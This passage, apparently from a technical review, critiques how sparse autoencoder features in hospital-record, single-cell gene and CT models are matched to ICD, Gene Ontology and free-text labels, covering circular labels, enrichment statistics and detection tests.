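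Retention ranged from 45% to 86%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the AUC fell only from 0.868 to 0.815. For Qwen3-8B-Base it fell from 0.792 to 0.630, which is better than chance but too low to sort questions by chapter. Hospital headers and billing habits can't explain all of the match, though words shared by both kinds of text still could.

The last experiment tested whether the directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, with no assigned role, as an orthopaedic specialist, and as a specialist in another field. For each answer, the researchers averaged the projection onto the musculoskeletal direction over all tokens and subtracted the average for all 17 chapters. Before any ratings came in, they recorded their prediction that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher value.

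An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which answer had which role. After three exclusions, 38 cases remained, with 194 judgments that weren't ties. The prediction was right for 55.7% of these judgments, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). It was right for 66% in the half of pairs with the largest activation differences and for 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter.

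The 76% figure calls for caution because the analysis plan listed breakdowns by type of comparison and by model, but not by the size of the difference. The two raters also judged the same pairs, so the 50 judgments aren't independent, and the reported p-value of 0.0003 is too small.

The roles could explain part of the result more simply. Raters preferred answers written with no role to those written as the wrong specialist by 50 to 20, and complained that the wrong specialist brought up blood diseases in questions about backs and knees. Such answers would naturally have less musculoskeletal activation. A rule that always ranked no role first, the matching specialist second and the wrong specialist last would have agreed with 127 of the 194 judgments (65%), although one could write that rule only after seeing the ratings. Comparing several answers written in the same role would show whether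 the activation predicts quality or only whether an answer stays on topic.

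## Hospital-record models: features compared with the codes they were trained on

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used ICD codes to label notes but did not give the codes to their models. Other medical models take codes as input. They process a patient's electronic health record (EHR) as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, and learn to predict the next ones. According to *Healthcare hasn't reached its 'MedGPT moment'* in Becker's Hospital Review, such a model estimates risk by generating many possible futures for a patient. If 60 out of 100 include a readmission, the estimated risk is 60%. Features from these models are easy to match to codes, but a match may show only that the code was in the input.

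### When the label is also in the input

An invented record of one hospital stay shows the problem:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | High BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart |
| 1 | Furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid |
| 2 | Low potassium |
| 4 | I50.9, the ICD-10-CM code for heart failure |

Suppose feature A is active whenever the code I50.9 (unspecified heart failure) appears, and feature B is active when furosemide follows a high BNP. Of 1,000 records, 100 contain I50.9. Feature B is active on 90 records, 70 of which contain the code. A researcher compares both features with the code, then deletes I50.9 from every record, runs the model again and compares the new activations with which records originally contained the code.

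| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, code in the input | 100% and 100% | 78% and 70% |
| Precision and recall, code deleted | Never active, so recall is 0% | 78% and 70% |

Feature A's perfect score is circular because the same code, I50.9, activates the feature and supplies the label. The score is therefore no evidence that the model can recognise heart failure from anything else, though Feature B, which scores lower, does provide that evidence. "This record contains I50.9" is still an accurate description of Feature A and could help someone trace a prediction.

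Deleting a single code may not be enough. I11.0, the code for heart disease caused by high blood pressure with heart failure, also records heart failure, and a code from an earlier stay might too. A researcher has to delete all of these codes. If the model processes events strictly in order, a simpler test is to look only at activations before the first such code. In the record above, activations on day 2 cannot depend on a code from day 4.

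### From single tokens to groups of 30

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured how closely features follow the input codes. They studied FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that represents each event as one token, such as a sepsis diagnosis or a troponin result in the highest fifth. They trained a separate SAE at each of ten points in the network. Each SAE has 3,072 features, 16 of which are active per token. The figures below come from INSPECT, a set of outpatient records for 19,000 patients.

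| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Layer 0 is the network's input, before the model has combined events, so a feature there can do little except detect tokens. INSPECT has only 220 token types. If the 45.7% refers to all 3,072 features, about 1,400 features each detect one token type, an average of more than six per type. A researcher could match nearly all of them to a correct vocabulary code, but the matches would not show what the model learned in training.

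By layer 6 the model has combined each event with earlier ones, and features cover many more token types. Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. They did not run the random-weight control, but the broadening probably comes from training, since Heap and colleagues saw none in random language models. However, a broad feature could be a mixture rather than a concept.

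Some of the layer-6 examples from MIMIC-IV look like clinical patterns. Feature 696 is active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. Feature 658 is active on high white cell counts and also on antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, which suggests a serious infection. Feature 60 is closer to a token detector, since 84% of its activation falls on warfarin, a blood thinner.

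Listing the tokens that activate a feature can also mislead at this depth. The model's representation of a potassium test, like that of the word "and" in Wu and colleagues' clinical notes, includes information from its context, so a feature may be active on the test because of a diagnosis three days earlier. To find out what activates the feature, a researcher has to change the earlier events and keep the potassium test.

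A token for the top fifth of troponin results is defined relative to the other results in the dataset, whereas a vocabulary term such as "raised troponin" usually refers to a laboratory's normal range. In intensive care, results in the third and fourth fifths may also be above normal. A feature that detects only the top fifth would then have low recall against the vocabulary term, even though its name seems to match.

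### How much of the 92.2% is due to common categories

At layer 6 on INSPECT, 92.2% of features had more than half of their activation in one broad category, such as laboratory tests, drugs or diagnoses, and 61.9% had more than 80% of it there. Sainsbury and colleagues call features above 50% "category-coherent".

The 92.2% should be compared with how common each category is in the data, but the paper doesn't report those frequencies. If laboratory tests made up 60% of all events, a feature active on random events would have about 60% of its activation on laboratory tests, and every such feature would count as coherent, whereas almost none would if no category exceeded 45% of events.

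Other figures in the paper suggest that common categories don't explain everything. The average entropy over categories at layer 6 was 0.43 nats, the equivalent of about 1.5 equally used categories. Random features would have roughly the same entropy as the data, which would be that low only if one category made up about 85% to 90% of events. The share of features above the 80% mark, 61.9%, supports the same conclusion.

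But one dominant token can make a feature look coherent. The warfarin feature would pass both thresholds even if the other 16% of its activation were spread over unrelated events. A better baseline would keep each feature's activations as they are, shuffle the token types among the categories, and count how many features still pass. Features that pass only because of one token would also pass after shuffling. If 80% of features did, the real categories would account for little of the 92.2%.

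Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that category coherence is a weaker property than monosemanticity, because the categories are so coarse. A feature active on sodium, troponin and blood sugar results counts as fully coherent, although no clinician would recognise it as one thing. The measure can also give a good feature a low score. A feature for normal sodium had 100% of its activation in one category, but a feature that captured the whole syndrome of sepsis might have less than half in any category, because sepsis shows up as a diagnosis, abnormal test results and several drugs.

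Training can also make features more coherent. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, assigned about 130 intensive-care measurements to clinical systems, such as cardiovascular and renal, and added a penalty that pushes each feature towards a single system. The features' coherence by system is therefore partly a result of the penalty, much as HARP's agreement with the UMLS is partly a result of its training. The design also helps with naming, because each feature comes with a time window as well as a set of measurements. A language model wrote the labels. Four clinicians gave the features average plausibility ratings of 4.07 to 4.40, presumably out of 5, but these ratings don't replace a detection test.

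### Features that change between training runs

Sainsbury and colleagues trained the INSPECT SAE three times from different random starting points and matched features across the runs. At layer 6, only 21% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every pair of runs, compared with 42.3% at layer 0. Random directions in a 384-dimensional space would almost never reach 0.7, so these matches aren't due to chance, but about four in five layer 6 features depend on the run.

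A researcher who assigned a code to all 3,072 features would therefore expect only about 645 of them to reappear in the next run. The list of matched codes could be more stable than the features, because two runs may split the same condition into different features. Reporting how many codes reappear, as well as how many features, would be useful.

Removing or weakening features did not clearly confirm their names. Warfarin raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and FlatASCEND reproduces this effect in the futures it generates. Sainsbury and colleagues picked features whose top tokens were high INR results and removed or weakened them. Three of the four experiments used the same kind of subtraction as Wu and colleagues. In the strongest experiment, the warfarin effect changed by −0.140, compared with an average of −0.055 for random sets of features. However, one random set changed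 it by about as much, and in all four experiments the result for the chosen features was within the range of the random sets. The name "high INR" describes the tokens that activate these features, but it isn't yet clear that the model uses the features to link warfarin to the INR.

### An ontology "distinct from" ICD

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, an abstract on ICML's website, compares features as a group with ICD. The SAEs were trained on a model of MIMIC-IV event sequences, and a language model interpreted their features. The researchers concluded that EHR models learn a clinical ontology "distinct from" ICD. They also found single features that are "candidate matches" to known clinical syndromes. The abstract doesn't give the names or number of these syndromes, or a measure of how much the ontology differs from ICD.

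A language model used to interpret features could favour familiar syndromes. Given a list of events such as low blood pressure, high lactate and antibiotics, it will probably label the feature "septic shock", whether the feature detects the syndrome or just one of the three events. A useful control would be to give it lists of events that often occur together but come from no single feature. If it assigned syndromes to those lists as often as to lists from real features, the matches would reflect the language model's own medical knowledge.

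In one of two checks, the researchers compared feature activations with held-out ICD phenotypes, which are disease categories built from ICD codes. The strength of this check depends on what "held-out" means. If they withheld the codes from the model's input, a match shows that the model can infer the disease from other events. If they only set aside some patients, whose records still contained the codes, a feature like A in the heart failure example would pass.

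The phenotype result is compatible with the claim of a distinct ontology. A feature can predict an ICD category well even if the full set of features groups diseases differently from ICD. For example, the features might place diabetic eye disease and diabetic kidney disease together, while ICD-9 lists the eye and kidney codes in separate chapters.

The other check was activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation in one run of the model with a value from another run and measure what changes later in the network. In a hypothetical case, they might copy the activation of an early "high lactate" feature from a patient with septic shock into a run on a patient without high lactate. If a later "septic shock" feature becomes more active, it depends on the earlier one. The abstract reports measurable effects of this kind and describes the syndrome features as built from lower-level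 ones. Patching tests whether the features are connected but not whether their names are correct, because the same result would occur if the later feature detected any severe illness.

### What disagreement with ICD could mean

A random grouping of features would also be distinct from ICD, so the size of the difference needs to be measured. One option is to count how often the features group together two codes from the same ICD chapter. With 17 random groups of equal size, this would happen for about 6% of pairs. A result of 7% would suggest that the features are almost unrelated to ICD's structure, while 60% would suggest that they follow most of it and differ in particular places.

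Some disagreement is also expected because most of these models never receive the ICD hierarchy. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they generally treat each diagnosis code as a separate identifier. Before training, two codes for heart failure are as unrelated as heart failure and a broken wrist, and the model can connect them only through the events around them. Adding the hierarchy improved predictions, which suggests that ICD contains useful relations the models hadn't fully learned, and this missing knowledge may explain some of the disagreement.

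A feature might group pneumonia, tests for levels of the antibiotic vancomycin, and acute kidney failure, which ICD classifies separately. The grouping may reflect a real clinical pattern, since vancomycin can damage the kidneys. It may instead reflect local practice, if the hospital orders kidney tests for everyone on vancomycin and its coders record kidney failure after small changes in the results. Or the SAE may have merged unrelated patterns.

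| Test | Clinical pattern | Local habit | Poor feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the SAE again | Usually returns | Usually returns | Usually disappears |
| Repeat at other hospitals | Returns | Weakens or disappears | Rarely returns |
| Physicians review the charts | Patients share an illness or complication | Patients share orders or coding | Patients share little |

Researchers could repeat the study on records from elsewhere. Burkhart, Rojas and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model trained on MIMIC-IV transfers to records from the University of Chicago Medical Center, and features could be carried over in the same way. eICU-CRD, another dataset in the FlatASCEND study, covers 208 hospitals, so researchers could check whether a grouping appears at most of them or only a few. But hospitals under the same payment rules share billing habits, so even a grouping that appears at all 208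 could come from billing. The US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015 offers another comparison, because coding changed abruptly without a change in the diseases themselves.

If the features contain new clinical structure, they should also predict outcomes better than a simple count of the codes. Sainsbury and colleagues made this comparison for deaths, using AUC:

| Records used | SAE features | Model's full vectors | Token counts |
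|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The features beat token counts only on eICU-CRD. On MIMIC-IV the full vectors did better than the counts, so the model had learned something the counts don't capture, but the SAE lost much of it. The INSPECT row is based on only 41 deaths. The time limits are essential. When the features covered whole MIMIC-IV stays, their AUC rose to 0.997, probably because events such as comfort care orders revealed the outcome, a circularity like the one with heart failure.

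Even a good overall score doesn't show whether the feature or the code is correct when they disagree about a patient. In the heart failure example, feature B was active on 20 records without I50.9 and inactive on 30 with it. If physicians found heart failure in 15 of the 20 charts, the codes would be incomplete and the feature's true precision would be 94% instead of 78%. If they found kidney disease instead, which can also raise BNP and be treated with furosemide, matching the feature to "heart failure" would be wrong for those patients.

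## Geneformer and scGPT: counting the features that no gene ontology term explains

Studies of AI models for scans, notes and hospital records seldom report how many of the models' features match no vocabulary term. An atlas of features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity, gives this count for every layer. It also includes tests of what a matched feature reveals about how a cell works.

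Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copied from each gene in each cell, which indicates how active the gene is. Geneformer and scGPT learn from these measurements of tens of millions of cells, much as language models learn from text. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* describes how both treat genes as tokens and learn to predict hidden information about some genes from the others. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by relative activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity level.

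The Gene Ontology (GO) is a curated vocabulary for what genes do, with entries such as "mitotic spindle organization", a step in cell division. Ontobee's *Gene Ontology* entry lists 51,811 terms in the July 2025 release, including some from other ontologies. The National Library of Medicine imports GO's identifiers, names and synonyms into the UMLS, so GO terms have concept unique identifiers (CUIs). Curators record which genes take part in each process. A researcher can therefore compare the genes that activate a feature with the genes listed under a term, without matching a phrase that describes the feature to a code.

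### From a feature to its top 20 genes

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, producing 82,525 live features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on K562 cells, a laboratory line derived from one patient's leukaemia, and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells. An earlier paper, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024), also matched features from single-cell models to GO terms.

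Each SAE encodes one gene token at a time, so a feature is active on particular genes in particular cells. Kendiukhov matched features to terms in three steps:

1. Average the feature's activation on each gene, and keep the 20 genes with the highest averages.
2. Count how many of the 20 are on a term's gene list, and compute the probability that 20 random genes would overlap with it at least as much (Fisher's exact test).
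3. Correct these probabilities for the number of terms tested, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

Besides GO, Kendiukhov used KEGG and Reactome, which list genes by pathway; STRING, which records interactions between proteins; and TRRUST, which lists the genes that each transcription factor controls. A transcription factor is a protein that switches genes on or off. A feature counts as annotated if at least one term passes.

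### One enrichment test by hand

Suppose there are only 20 genes, five of which belong to the term "cell division". A feature's top four genes include three of those five. The probability that four random genes would include at least three is

$$P = \frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{5}{4}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{150 + 5}{4{,}845} = 0.032$$

The denominator counts all ways to choose four genes from 20, and the numerator counts those with three or four cell division genes.

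On its own, 0.032 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the researcher tests many terms, some will pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank $i$ a limit of $0.05 \times i/m$. It accepts every term up to the last rank whose p-value is within its limit. With five terms:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
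| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 ("cell division") | 0.032 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

With 5,000 terms, the p-value limit at rank 1 is 0.00001. Yet if a term lists 50 of 10,000 genes, a feature would receive that term with only four of its top 20 genes on the list (p ≈ 0.0000025).

### General terms and overlapping gene lists

Broad terms cause false matches when the test's background, the list of genes that could have been chosen, is wrong. A gene that is inactive in K562 cells can never be among a feature's top 20. Suppose "metabolic process" covers 6,000 of 20,000 human genes (30%) but 4,800 of the 8,000 genes active in these cells (60%). A meaningless feature, whose top genes are a random draw from the active ones, will have about 12 metabolic genes in its top 20. For 12 genes, p = 0.60 against the active genes but p = 0.005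 against all human genes. About 5% of such features would have 16 or more, enough to pass the limit of 0.00001 with the wrong background, and that rate is for only one of GO's many broad terms.

*Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* reports simulations on random genes. With the wrong background, some gene sets, including ones related to cancer, falsely appeared enriched in all 100 runs. Researchers can also exclude very large terms. *Enhancing Interpretation of Functional Enrichment Analysis Results with Advanced Network Visualizations* gives 500 genes as a common maximum. Kendiukhov specifies neither a background nor a maximum term size.

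Because gene lists share genes, a feature that overlaps with one list by chance can match several. A gene listed under "mitotic spindle organization" also counts towards the broader terms above it, and KEGG and Reactome have their own lists for cell division. In the Geneformer atlas, 43,241 annotated features have 336,067 matches, or about eight each. A feature's related matches may all depend on the same few genes, so they are not independent evidence.

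Even with the right background, some random gene lists would receive a term. The share would be at most about 5% if the correction covers all terms for a feature together, but it could reach 23% if the correction covers each of the five databases separately. Kendiukhov reports no result for random gene lists, so it is unclear how far the published annotation rates exceed chance.

A follow-up, Kendiukhov's *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), contains a probable false match. It labels one Geneformer feature "Herpes simplex infection", although the input was leukaemia cells from a gene-silencing experiment. Pathway lists for an infection include human genes that the virus exploits or that respond to it, and those genes have other functions in uninfected cells. Linking this label to its UMLS code would make the feature appear to detect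 a viral disease.

### How many features have no term

Across all layers, 39,284 of Geneformer's 82,525 features (48%) have no annotation. The share ranges from 41% in layer 0 to 55% in layer 8. In scGPT, 69% of features have none. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT may spread information more evenly over its features because it receives activity levels instead of ranks. But the two sets of SAEs also learned from different cells, so the models may not be the only cause of the difference.

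A missing annotation doesn't establish a coverage gap. The feature may represent a process that no database lists, much as an imaging model may learn CT patterns that reports don't describe. But it may also mix several processes, none of which has enough genes in the top 20, or represent a process with a term that lists too few genes for the test to detect.

Short gene lists are a problem for scGPT. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) calculated that a GO process has on average only 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT received in their study. They trained SAEs on scGPT and on scVI, a smaller model, and showed an immunologist 20 randomly chosen features from each. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor enrichment analysis could provide an interpretation, so missing database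 entries are unlikely to be the only reason that features go unexplained.

Claye and colleagues also chose genes differently. For a cell that activates a feature, they found the most similar cells that don't, replaced the activity of one gene at a time with its value in those cells, and measured how much the feature's activation fell. This favours genes that influence the feature over genes that only correlate with it. The immunologist named some features after cell types, such as "Myocytes" (muscle cells), which are names that a list of processes would not include.

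The count also depends on the vocabulary. When Kendiukhov compared scGPT's layer 7 features with 56 cell types, 99% had at least one match, whereas 32% had a match in the gene databases. The cell-type test is too lenient to identify the meaningful features, because nearly every feature passes it.

Some unannotated features may not represent biology. Only 27 of the 189 (14%) Geneformer features that align with the main directions of variation in the model's vectors have a term. Among layer 0 features that recur in at least four layers, only 3.7% do. These features might track something general, such as a gene's position in the ranking, although Kendiukhov did not test this.

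### Guilt by association

To find out whether unannotated features are noise, Kendiukhov examined which features are active together. For features $i$ and $j$, the pointwise mutual information is

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the share of gene tokens on which both are active. If each is active on 1% of tokens, they should coincide on 0.01% by chance. If they coincide on 0.08%, the PMI is $\log_2 8 = 3$. An algorithm then grouped features with high PMI into modules, such as one for the cell cycle and one for immune signalling.

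Between 95% and 98.5% of unannotated features share a module with annotated ones. Kendiukhov concludes from this that most unannotated features are not random noise. Biologists call this kind of inference guilt by association, where a gene that behaves like genes of known function probably has a related function.

But Kendiukhov also points out that each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which cover 96% to 99.5% of all features. Sharing a module with an annotated feature may therefore be almost unavoidable. The atlas has the figures to check this for four layers:

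| Geneformer layer | Unannotated features | Share in a module with annotated features | Share of all features in any module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2,193 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 2,015 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 2,426 | 96.2% | 97.7% |

In every layer, unannotated features are slightly less likely to belong to a module than features overall. At layer 5, 103 of the 104 features outside any module are unannotated. The high percentages of unannotated features in modules therefore result from the size of the modules.

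Kendiukhov also objects that features can be active together because they share statistical properties rather than biology, and that nobody has tested the unannotated ones by perturbing cells. When Kendiukhov grouped unannotated features by their top genes instead, only 2% to 3% formed clusters of their own, including one for ribosomal proteins.

Module membership would be better evidence if it could predict the terms of features that are already annotated. To test this, a researcher could hide some of those terms, guess them from the rest of the module, and compare the guesses with those from a random module of the same size. With about 570 features per module at layer 11, the guesses would probably be vague.

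### What happens when a feature is removed

Removing a feature gives more direct evidence about its role in the model. In the follow-up, Kendiukhov set each of 4,065 layer 5 features to zero and counted how many features in three later layers changed clearly. Eight of the 20 most influential features (40%) had no annotation, compared with 46% of all the features tested, so unannotated features seem to influence the model about as much as annotated ones. This doesn't show that they represent biology, because a feature for a gene's rank could also affect many later features.

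Studying only well-annotated features can therefore distort the results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, measured how often a removed feature shares a term with the features it affects. The rate was 52.4% for features chosen for their good annotations, but 21.5% and 26.3% for two random selections. Shuffling the terms among features, to estimate how often they match by chance, gave 8.5%, and 23.4% for SAEs trained on several tissues.

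For the atlas, Kendiukhov also tested whether annotated features do what their names suggest. He removed 50 well-annotated features at layer 11, one at a time, and compared the change in the model's output for genes on the term's list with the change for other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the highest was 114.5. But removing a feature directly alters only the tokens on which it is active, and the feature received its term because those genes are on the term's list, so a ratio above 1 is expected even if the name is wrong. A fairer control would compare the term with other gene lists that share as many of the feature's top genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, but that test used the same placeholder activity level for every gene.

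### Silencing 48 transcription factors

If the model has learned how genes control one another, silencing a transcription factor should change the features for the genes it controls. Kendiukhov tested this with K562 cells in which other researchers had silenced one gene at a time. The test used 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors listed in TRRUST.

Silencing changed at least one of the model's features for 92 of the 100 genes. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of the responding features included more of its known targets than expected. They did for only three of the 48 factors (6.2%), far below the 30% set as the criterion for success. If each test used a 5% threshold without further correction, about 2.4 would pass by chance. The phrase "minimal regulatory logic" in the paper's title refers to this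 result.

K562 cells might be too uniform for an SAE to learn regulation from, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs with half the data from immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11, five of the 48 transcription factors passed (10.4%), but none of the three that had passed before did. Between zero and four passed at the other three layers tested. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the SAE. The change in which factors passed also suggests that many of the passes are due to chance.

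The test may miss real regulation, though, because on average only 2.5 features responded to each silenced gene and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. In the circuit-tracing paper, gene pairs from connected features matched TRRUST 1.12 times as often as expected, but they matched ChIP-seq data, which record where transcription factors attach to DNA, 2.06 times as often as expected.

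A better reference didn't make the features good predictors of the results of silencing experiments. Kendiukhov found that in K562 cells, the features correctly predicted the direction of change for 52.08% of 785,087 gene pairs. Because most predicted and most observed changes were decreases, 52.06% would have agreed by chance. For the 3,545 pairs with ChIP-seq support, the advantage over chance was 0.89 percentage points.

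The models' vectors contain some regulatory information. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues*, used the similarity of two genes' vectors to help predict whether TRRUST lists them as a transcription factor and its target. In kidney cells, this raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.627. But when neither gene appeared in the pairs used to fit the predictor, the gain was at most 0.003 in any tissue. The models may encode information about particular genes without having learned a general rule for how regulation works.

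### Genes that rise together

Both models learn by predicting hidden genes from the rest of the cell, and they can do this by learning which genes tend to be active together. For example, the enzymes HMGCR and SQLE both help make cholesterol, and their genes are expressed together because the transcription factor SREBF2 switches both on when cholesterol runs low. A model can predict one gene from the other without representing SREBF2's role, and "cholesterol biosynthesis" would be an accurate name for a feature active on both.

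Suppose a researcher silences HMGCR. The cell makes less cholesterol, SREBF2 becomes more active, and SQLE expression rises. Someone who knew only that the feature links HMGCR and SQLE would have expected SQLE to fall. Kendiukhov suggests training future models to predict the effects of such interventions, because training on data from undisturbed cells does little to make a model distinguish genes that affect each other from genes that merely rise and fall together.

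## Glyph: CT features that reports and codes do not describe

About half of Geneformer's features have no gene ontology term, and it is hard to tell which of these represent real biology. An unexplained CT feature is easier to investigate because a radiologist can open the scans that activate it and look for what they share. *Glyph*, which Robbie Holland and colleagues published in November 2026, describes one feature that radiologists recognised this way and another they still can't explain.

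Glyph names each feature in free text and doesn't assign UMLS codes. The researchers compare the features with Phecodes, which are groups of ICD codes, but only to see which better predict later disease. Readers could mistake the feature labels for ICD codes, because each is a letter for the source (I for images, R for reports, L for laboratory values) followed by a number. For example, I21 is a feature for ascites in Glyph but the code for a heart attack in ICD-10.

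### From 4,285 features to 397

Holland and colleagues started with 14,652 Stanford patients who had an abdominal CT. They trained separate SAEs on Merlin's image vectors, vectors of the radiology reports and vectors of laboratory results. The SAEs learned 343 image features, 3,315 report features and 627 laboratory features, or 4,285 in total.

The team then tested every feature against 141 diseases that first appeared in patients' records one to four years after the scan. About 30,000 of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs would pass the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the team divided 0.05 by the number of pairs to get a threshold of $8.28 \times 10^{-8}$. At this threshold, higher activation was associated with higher disease risk in 4,463 pairs, involving 397 features. Half of these pairs involved image features, which made up 8% of all features.

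Glyph named only the 397 predictive features. This selection would probably exclude a feature for a harmless anatomical variant, even if its meaning were clear, so Glyph's naming success rates don't apply to the other 3,888 features.

### Naming a feature from 40 patients

For each feature, Holland and colleagues randomly draw 20 samples from the top quarter of its positive activations. They add 20 samples on which the feature is inactive or nearly inactive. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the radiology reports or laboratory results of these 40 patients and completes a sentence that begins "This cohort is characterized by". Even for image features, it receives only the reports, not the scans.

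The silent samples help prevent names that fit nearly everyone, such as "liver". The instructions also specify that the name should be a positive finding, which excludes names such as "no evidence of bowel obstruction", and should apply to more than 80% of the activating samples.

The model may join findings with "and" or "or" in a feature's name. Feature L92, for example, is named "monocytosis or neutrophilia", an excess of either of two kinds of white blood cell. Such a name can describe a mixed feature accurately, but a code for only one of the findings would not.

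### A pass mark of 30 out of 40

The detection test uses new patients. The judge, again a language model, receives the name and 40 shuffled samples, 20 that activate the feature and 20 that don't. It knows that exactly half belong to the group and has to mark each one. Holland and colleagues call a feature interpretable if the judge gets at least 75% right, or 30 of the 40. A judge who flipped a coin for each sample would pass with probability

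$$P = \frac{1}{2^{40}} \sum_{k=30}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \approx 0.11\%$$

A judge who followed the instructions and marked exactly 20 samples at random would pass 0.19% of the time. Guessing this way on all 397 features would produce less than one pass on average, so almost none of Glyph's named features passed by luck.

The main test set also seems to have been excluded from Merlin's training. It has 5,137 scans from the same hospital, the same number that Blankemeier and colleagues held out for testing. But both the naming and the test concentrate on strong activations, so a name can pass even if it doesn't fit the weaker ones, which are three times as numerous.

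### Findings that usually occur together

As with the chest drain and the pneumothorax, a name can pass the test because it describes something that usually accompanies the true finding. Suppose a feature is named "cirrhosis" but is actually active when the spleen is enlarged, which cirrhosis often causes. Of the 20 activating scans, 16 come from patients with cirrhosis, compared with one of 20 randomly chosen scans where the feature is inactive.

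| Name given to the feature | Correct answers, silent scans chosen at random | Correct answers, silent scans from patients with cirrhosis and a normal spleen |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged spleen | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Cirrhosis | 35 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

The name "cirrhosis" passes with a score of 87.5% when the silent scans are chosen at random. It fails only when the silent scans also come from patients with cirrhosis. Holland and colleagues suggest such comparisons for future work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a version of this test for language models, in which the harder silent examples are texts that activate another feature with a similar decoder vector.

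A phrase from radiology reports can closely match a CT-based disease predictor without describing the disease. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors for 221 disease categories from hospital records, then found the report phrase closest to each predictor. A single phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the closest match for 20 categories, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. These categories may be connected by age, since calcium builds up as people get older.

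When the researchers allowed only phrases that clinicians had accepted as evidence for the disease, the average AUROC for 86 of the categories was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before this restriction. Predictors could achieve good accuracy with either kind of evidence, so you couldn't tell from the score alone which kind a predictor used.

The test also doesn't show whether a name fits one feature or several. Two Glyph features, L62 and L94, are both named "low serum albumin" (albumin is the main protein in blood plasma), and both will pass if the name suits both. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 language model features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them.

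McCann proposes a score that tests a name against the $k$ features most similar to feature $f$:

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

Here $t^+$ is a text that activates $f$ but not its neighbour $g$, $t^-$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is the judge's estimate that the named feature is active. If "low serum albumin" fits L62 and L94 equally well, the judge ranks the two texts correctly half the time, and the score is 0.5. If L94 were active only on the lowest albumin values, a more specific name could score higher.

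A low score wouldn't make the shared name false, and both features could still correctly receive the same UMLS code.

### What 52.5% measures

On the main test set, 88.6% of the predictive report features passed, compared with 52.5% of the image features. Among the report features, 76.6% passed at a community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic.

The test is easier for report features because their vectors come from the same text that the judge reads. An image feature can pass only if radiologists also wrote down what activates it. The 52.5% figure therefore depends on radiologists' reporting habits as well as on the features.

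The size of this effect is easy to work out for a perfect feature. Suppose the feature is active exactly when a finding is present, and radiologists leave the finding out of a fraction $m$ of the reports on those patients. The judge marks every report that mentions it, then guesses among the rest until 20 are marked. The expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

Accuracy is 83% when 20% of mentions are missing, exactly 75% when a third are missing, and 67% when half are missing. So even a perfect image feature will tend to fail once radiologists omit its finding for more than a third of the patients who have it.

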